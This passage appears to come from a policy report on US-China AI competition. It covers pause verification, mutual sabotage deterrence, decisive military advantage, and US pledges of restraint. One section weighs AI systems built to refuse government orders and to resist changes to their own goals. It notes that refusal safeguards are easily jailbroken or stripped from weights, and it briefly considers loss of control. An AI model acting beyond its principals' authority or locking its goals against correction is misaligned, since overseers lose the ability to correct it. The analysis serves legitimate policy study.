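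Plan A's answer is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, in which each side could wreck the other's computing power if the deal broke down. In Gan's game, this would make cheating less attractive. If a cheat caught by inspectors ended up with 0.6 instead of 1.0 because its rival had shut down the cheat's chips, a 27% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, down from 32%. Cooperation would then last until about month 24.

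But a country planning a breakout could use the switches first. If it could disable its rival's chips on the day it began, the rival would have nothing to restart, and the response window would disappear. The switches would be safe only if neither side could expect to disable the other's chips without losing its own. Nuclear powers solved a similar problem by putting missiles on submarines that an enemy can't find, but a data centre can't be hidden if its chips are known and inspectors visit regularly.

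### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI risks for several years without coming near a pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities made by the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments.

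In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump prefers that name for AI of any kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. China described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither government promised to limit anything. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he wasn't looking to open up American AI to China because the United States was ahead by at least a year.

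If he was right about the lead, Gan's model suggests he drew the wrong lesson from it. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout, which makes a mutual pause safer for the United States than in the six-month example. China would be harder to persuade, because a country that expects to lose a race has less to gain from an agreement that freezes it in second place. When Gan gives the leader 60% of the control in a race instead of 50%, cooperation ends at month 2.9.

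On 10 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which to share. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger for an alert.

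Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is a much vaguer commitment. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Press coverage of the summit does not make clear whether officials held the dialogue session planned for that month.

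Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the best defence against Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. In Gan's model, chip restrictions lengthen the response window. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Slowing diffusion by half, for instance by protecting American research from spies, raises it to 14.9 months. Such measures would help the United States to trust a pause, but Chinese officials complained about them in 2024. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures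 against the new limits.

None of these agreements has verification or enforcement. The warning channel depends on a government choosing to report its own accident, and it would not reveal a secret project. The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check, since an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it. In Gan's terms, monitoring between the two countries is zero, and at that level both race. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still saw some value in talks that helped each government understand the risks. If both came to believe that a race had a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, they would at least have the motive to pay for inspectors that Gan's model takes for granted.

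## A party that could gain overwhelming power: threats of sabotage and promises of restraint

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both assume that if one country cheats, the others can still respond, by attacking its data centres or restarting their own AI programmes. A country with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that let it impose its will on its rivals indefinitely, would no longer have to fear such a response.

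A country might also gain this power without breaking any agreement, for instance by pulling ahead after a pause ended. Its rivals would then depend on its promise not to use the power against them, and would have to decide, while they could still fight, whether to believe it.

### Could AI give one country such an advantage?

The main argument that one party could gain overwhelming power starts from the speed of AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A country that started six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress before the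 rival began.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage a country might gain. With "subnuclear dominance", it could wreck a rival's power grid and water systems but couldn't stop the rival's nuclear missiles. With a "strategic monopoly", it could stop the missiles too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting the missiles down after launch. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

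*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country might reach the second level. Pimpale thinks the cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can reach about 200 metres below the surface, but watching every ocean would take huge numbers of satellites, plus underwater drones to follow any submarines they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space could stop missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth.

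Pimpale predicts that AI will cut costs tenfold, but his figures leave room for doubt. He points out that two American rocket companies spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21–22% on sales and administration, most of it for mental work. If a company spent 40% on the first, 21% on the second and 39% on production, and AI removed nine tenths of the first two costs and half of the third, the total would fall to about a quarter, not a tenth. Pimpale does expect bigger savings on components and military products. But in his example, where a $10 million interceptor has to stop a $1 million missile, he supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold fall he predicts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

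A first strike also has to be almost perfect. Suppose it had a 95% chance of destroying each of China's roughly 600 warheads, and missile defences had a 95% chance of stopping each survivor. If these chances were independent, an average of 1.5 warheads would still get through, and the chance that none did would be only about 22%. In practice, one undetected submarine could carry dozens of warheads. Rodriguez summarises a similar point from her interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write about AI and nuclear deterrence: even a 95% effective first strike wouldn't change the stakes.

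Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give other reasons to doubt that one party would gain overwhelming power. AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, and China could probably steal an American model. A rival could also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and it would have years to react as thousands of satellites went up.

A lead of a few months in AI probably wouldn't defeat a large nuclear arsenal, but a lead worth decades of ordinary research might. Nuclear weapons also protect a country's survival better than they protect a treaty. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence doesn't rule out coercion. A country whose non-nuclear capabilities far exceeded its rivals' might be able to break an AI agreement and make sanctions too painful for anyone to impose, even if it could never safely invade them.

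### Deterrence by sabotage

Pimpale suggests that a country falling behind in AI could build more nuclear weapons, but it might pay more for each new silo than the leader would pay to counter it. It could instead try to stop the leader's AI project before the gap grew too large. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such interference already restrains the great powers, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

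They describe a ladder of escalating attacks:

- spying on a rival's AI developers;
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
- physical attacks on the same targets;
- attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

They think large AI projects are very hard to protect. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff.

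Hendrycks and colleagues are as sceptical as Hobbes was of promises not backed by force. They write that "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Schell's 1982 remedy was to take force away from states, but under MAIM each state keeps its own force and uses it to stop others from gaining too much power. MAIM also differs from the weaponless deterrence in his 1984 plan because a state has to act before a rival's project succeeds and may be unable to act afterwards.

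Each side does have to give up protection for its own AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. They would also put data centres far from cities, set out in advance how responses would escalate, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying.

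Hendrycks and Khoja, a colleague from the Center for AI Safety, later defended the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that a minimal version needs no new treaty but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement. The more stable versions are therefore close to an arms control agreement with sabotage as the penalty, much like the MIRI draft with its Protective Actions. The main difference is that MIRI's draft would ban nearly all frontier training, while Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to stop bids for dominance.

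Sabotage may not be much of a deterrent, however. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from analysts at RAND that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If so, it might as well try. Suppose that a balance of power is worth 3 to a state and a successful bid for dominance is worth 5. If sabotage wrecks the project, the state returns to the balance but has wasted an investment worth 1, leaving it with 2. When sabotage works with probability *s*, a bid is worth

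5(1 − *s*) + 2*s* = 5 − 3*s*,

which is less than 3 only if *s* is above two thirds. If the wasted investment is worth only 0.25, sabotage has to work about 89% of the time. This is Iklé's "heads you lose, tails we're even" again.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't give up. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research. If the threats focused on the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. A state that fortified its data centres and refused inspections would also reveal its intentions, which could justify stronger action. These are good reasons to think that threats would slow a race, but weaker reasons to think they would prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, doubt that any state would persist against such a response.

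### Visibility, red lines and escalation

To sabotage a dangerous project, a state first has to recognise it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack an ordinary project. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model built comparatively cheaply.

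False alarms about bids for dominance could outnumber correct ones. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is such a bid, and intelligence agencies correctly flag 90% of these bids but wrongly flag 5% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 real bids and 49 ordinary projects, so 73% of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their plan, and that the inspections they propose would help. They are right about the race. But a policy of attacking early makes each false alarm more dangerous, and a developer that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its work. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who can see how far a model has progressed may be able to steal it. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested counting such theft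 as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. That makes sense for the thief, but the victim would probably see the theft as an attempt to win the race.

A nuclear strike is obvious, but AI improves gradually, so a country can approach superintelligence in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem." Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an intelligence recursion as the red line. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines, noting that no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Small early attacks could also show a rival that it had gone too far.

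Vague lines probably work better for blackouts than for research, because everyone notices when a country's electricity fails, but few outsiders would notice if AI systems went from doing 60% of a company's research to doing 90%. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), sabotage can also work only if rivals can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time. If a recursion took six months to produce superintelligence and spies needed two months to notice it, a rival would have four months left to act. If it took three weeks, the rival would find out too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. If those projections are wrong, Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line earlier, which would require more inspections.

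Even a state that saw the danger in time might be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a high risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that preference by hardening its data centres and promising massive retaliation, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

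Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics wrongly assume their plan depends on retaliation. Sabotage disables a project in advance, so it can work even if the victim never learns who did it. The difficulty of tracing cyberattacks therefore doesn't defeat the plan, but the victim might still retaliate. They also argue that norms will change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the strikes on Iran left inspectors unable to account for its uranium.

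In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a rough probability for each step of the argument. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show how several fairly likely steps can be unlikely to all occur.

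The leader's nuclear arsenal protects its data centres today, and a rival's arsenal protects that rival for as long as the arsenal can survive a first strike. A rival therefore has most reason to attack when it thinks its arsenal could survive a first strike now but soon won't be able to. Powell says this kind of shift in power can cause a war.

### Why it is hard to promise restraint

The leader might avoid such an attack by convincing its rivals that they would be safe even if it gained overwhelming power. Patell and Guest study how the United States could do this, a strategy they call restraint. Rivals fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". Restraint would also serve American interests, because a war with China would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. This partly answers Pimpale,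 who thinks a leading country has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the trailing country.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles: power may shift, and so may intentions. Other countries limit what the United States can do today, so its present conduct is weak evidence of how it would behave without those limits. Penalties that look large now could also become trivial, since a trillion-dollar fine would matter little to a country whose economy had grown thirtyfold. Intentions may shift because a new president may have different aims, or because the same president may want more as dominance comes within reach.

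Their model shows how much doubt about intentions a rival can tolerate. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the rival 20, and that being trampled would cost it 100. If the leader is restrained today but has a probability *p* of turning aggressive once it gains the advantage, waiting costs the rival 100*p* on average. The rival stays at peace only if

100*p* ≤ 20, or *p* ≤ 20%.

If the chance of such a change is 5% a year, the cumulative chance passes 20% in the fifth year. This assumes that nothing else would stop the new leaders.

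Patell and Guest show that a restrained state can't distinguish itself from an aggressive one by paying a cost that it bears whatever it does later. Heavy US spending on research to make its AI systems follow rules, for example, would not by itself show good intentions.

Suppose that the leader would also lose 20 in a war, and that the rival will attack unless the leader gives up some amount *m* to prove its good intentions. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominance, so it will give up at most 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader will give up as much as 120, because it avoids the same loss and can later gain dominance, which it values at 100. An aggressive leader would therefore give up any amount that a restrained one would, so the rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of leader it faces. Spreading the sacrifice over future years makes no difference if the leader has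 to make it whether or not it keeps its word.

### Pledges and assets in escrow

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise can work better. In the example, an aggressive leader keeps its promise if the penalty is at least 100, the value it places on dominance. Both kinds of leader would make the promise, so the rival still wouldn't know which kind it faced. But it wouldn't need to, because neither kind would gain by dominating it.

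A public pledge gives the leader a reason to show restraint, because breaking it would put the leader's reputation at risk. The United States could promise to respect its rivals' sovereignty and give Congress more control over the use of force, so that a president who broke the promise would also have to defy Congress. The wording of the law would matter. One proposed law defined a significant armed conflict as combat operations involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

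Reputation restrains a state only if somebody punishes it for breaking a promise. American voters might not mind their government breaking a promise to a rival, especially if they gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think breaking a promise would still do such a state some harm, since it might prefer to be admired and rich rather than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough to deter it.

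Escrow would put something more tangible at risk, because the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Money works badly because the third party eventually has to return it, and an aggressive government could wait until then before breaking its promise. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Plan A's data centres in third countries would give other governments similar leverage over the two powers.

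The right size for the deposit is hard to set. If the United States put a tenth of its yearly output into escrow and its economy then doubled every year for five years, the deposit would equal only 0.3% of output. The deposit could grow with the economy, but Congress would be unlikely to approve even the first payment. An aggressive United States might also take its chips back by force, though it would have to strike the rival and the chips at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

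Another gap would remain even with more chips. By the time the United States was ready to overpower a rival, its AI might already have designed the weapons. Losing the chips would then hurt the US economy, but the weapons would still work.

Patell and Guest suggest making the punishment automatic, so that it doesn't depend on a third party's courage. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres. But a rival that could fake evidence of such a strike could then shut down American defences. All these arrangements would require the United States to give up some sovereignty, which Patell and Guest don't expect it to accept today.

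### AI systems that refuse to help

The strongest assurance would make it impossible to overturn an agreement by force, instead of only penalizing the attempt. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It wouldn't depend on what later leaders wanted, or on a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of dominance.

The guarantee could cover what AI systems are able to do or what they are willing to do. To limit what systems are able to do, developers would remove dangerous abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons, or chips with built-in limits would stop anyone from training systems that have them. Under a guarantee about willingness, the systems would have these abilities but would refuse to use them, even if the government asked.

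Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States could require these specifications to include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest compare this with proposals for "treaty-following AI", which would obey agreements such as the United Nations Charter. If a general asked such a system to plan a surprise attack on China's submarines, it would refuse, and the general would need to find another way to plan the attack.

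Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do in advance that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage. He mentions rules of this kind as one possible exception, but doubts that the United States would accept such tight constraints. Patell and Guest also describe several technical problems.

The first difficulty is making the systems reliable. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can also remove, at little cost, much of its training to refuse requests. The American government would probably have that access.

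A rival would have to verify that every powerful system it knew about had the safeguard, and that there were no others. Ruling out others is harder, because one hidden data centre could run a model without any safeguard. Inspectors would also need to check that nobody had altered a model after it was approved. But the United States would want to keep its most advanced models secret, partly so that China couldn't copy them.

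AI systems may also help to build their successors, so a model that refuses to plan an attack might still help to design a better one that would plan it. Developers could try to make each system refuse to build a successor without the same safeguard. But that would mean deliberately making AI goals hard to change, and people may need to change them if the systems turn out to be dangerous. Whoever wrote the first rules could also lock in bad ones.

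Finally, a country can use peaceful research for war. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to design a cheaper radar satellite for monitoring fishing. The same satellite could help find submarines. Refusing every such request would make the system much less useful for science and industry, but accepting them could help a government gain a decisive advantage, even if the system never planned an attack. People could then use the resulting weapons without any help from AI.

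Patell and Guest also consider constraints on the weapons themselves. An "active shield" would fire only in response to an attack. Its sensors would have to detect who had attacked first, and each government would have a reason to try to fool them. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile if it entered a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check. But such rules would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the other side's arsenal.

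A safeguard that a government can remove still has some value. If changing the specification required a public process, and auditors had to report any military model that lacked the safeguard, a government that wanted to overpower a rival would have to take steps that people might notice. That would make a pledge harder to break and might give the rival some warning.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

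Patell and Guest concede that complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But a real rival would be uncertain whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain it, and whether the United States would use it to override others' interests.

Suppose that China puts the first two chances at 70% each and the third at 60%. The overall chance of being trampled is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%. In the earlier example, China preferred war when this chance was above 20%, so it would attack. If pledges, diplomacy and inspections lowered the third chance from 60% to 40%, the overall chance would fall to 19.6%, just below the threshold. China would then no longer want to start a war, even though it would still think betrayal quite possible.

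A rival that expected to catch up within a few years might also need to trust American leaders only until then. Doubts about whether sabotage would work also make reassurance easier. If an attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the American project, China would often fight a war and still face the danger, so the threshold for attacking would double to 40%. But the same doubts would make China's threats a weaker deterrent, so the United States would have less to fear from racing ahead.

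A promise of restraint does not address a rival's fear of an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to feel threatened whether the leader controls its superintelligence or loses control of it, and the promise covers only the first case. In the example, American assurances had lowered China's risk of being trampled to 19.6%, below the threshold that would justify an attack that was sure to work. If China also saw a 10% chance that the United States would lose control of its AI, with equally bad results for China, the total danger would rise to about 28%, which is enough to justify that attack.
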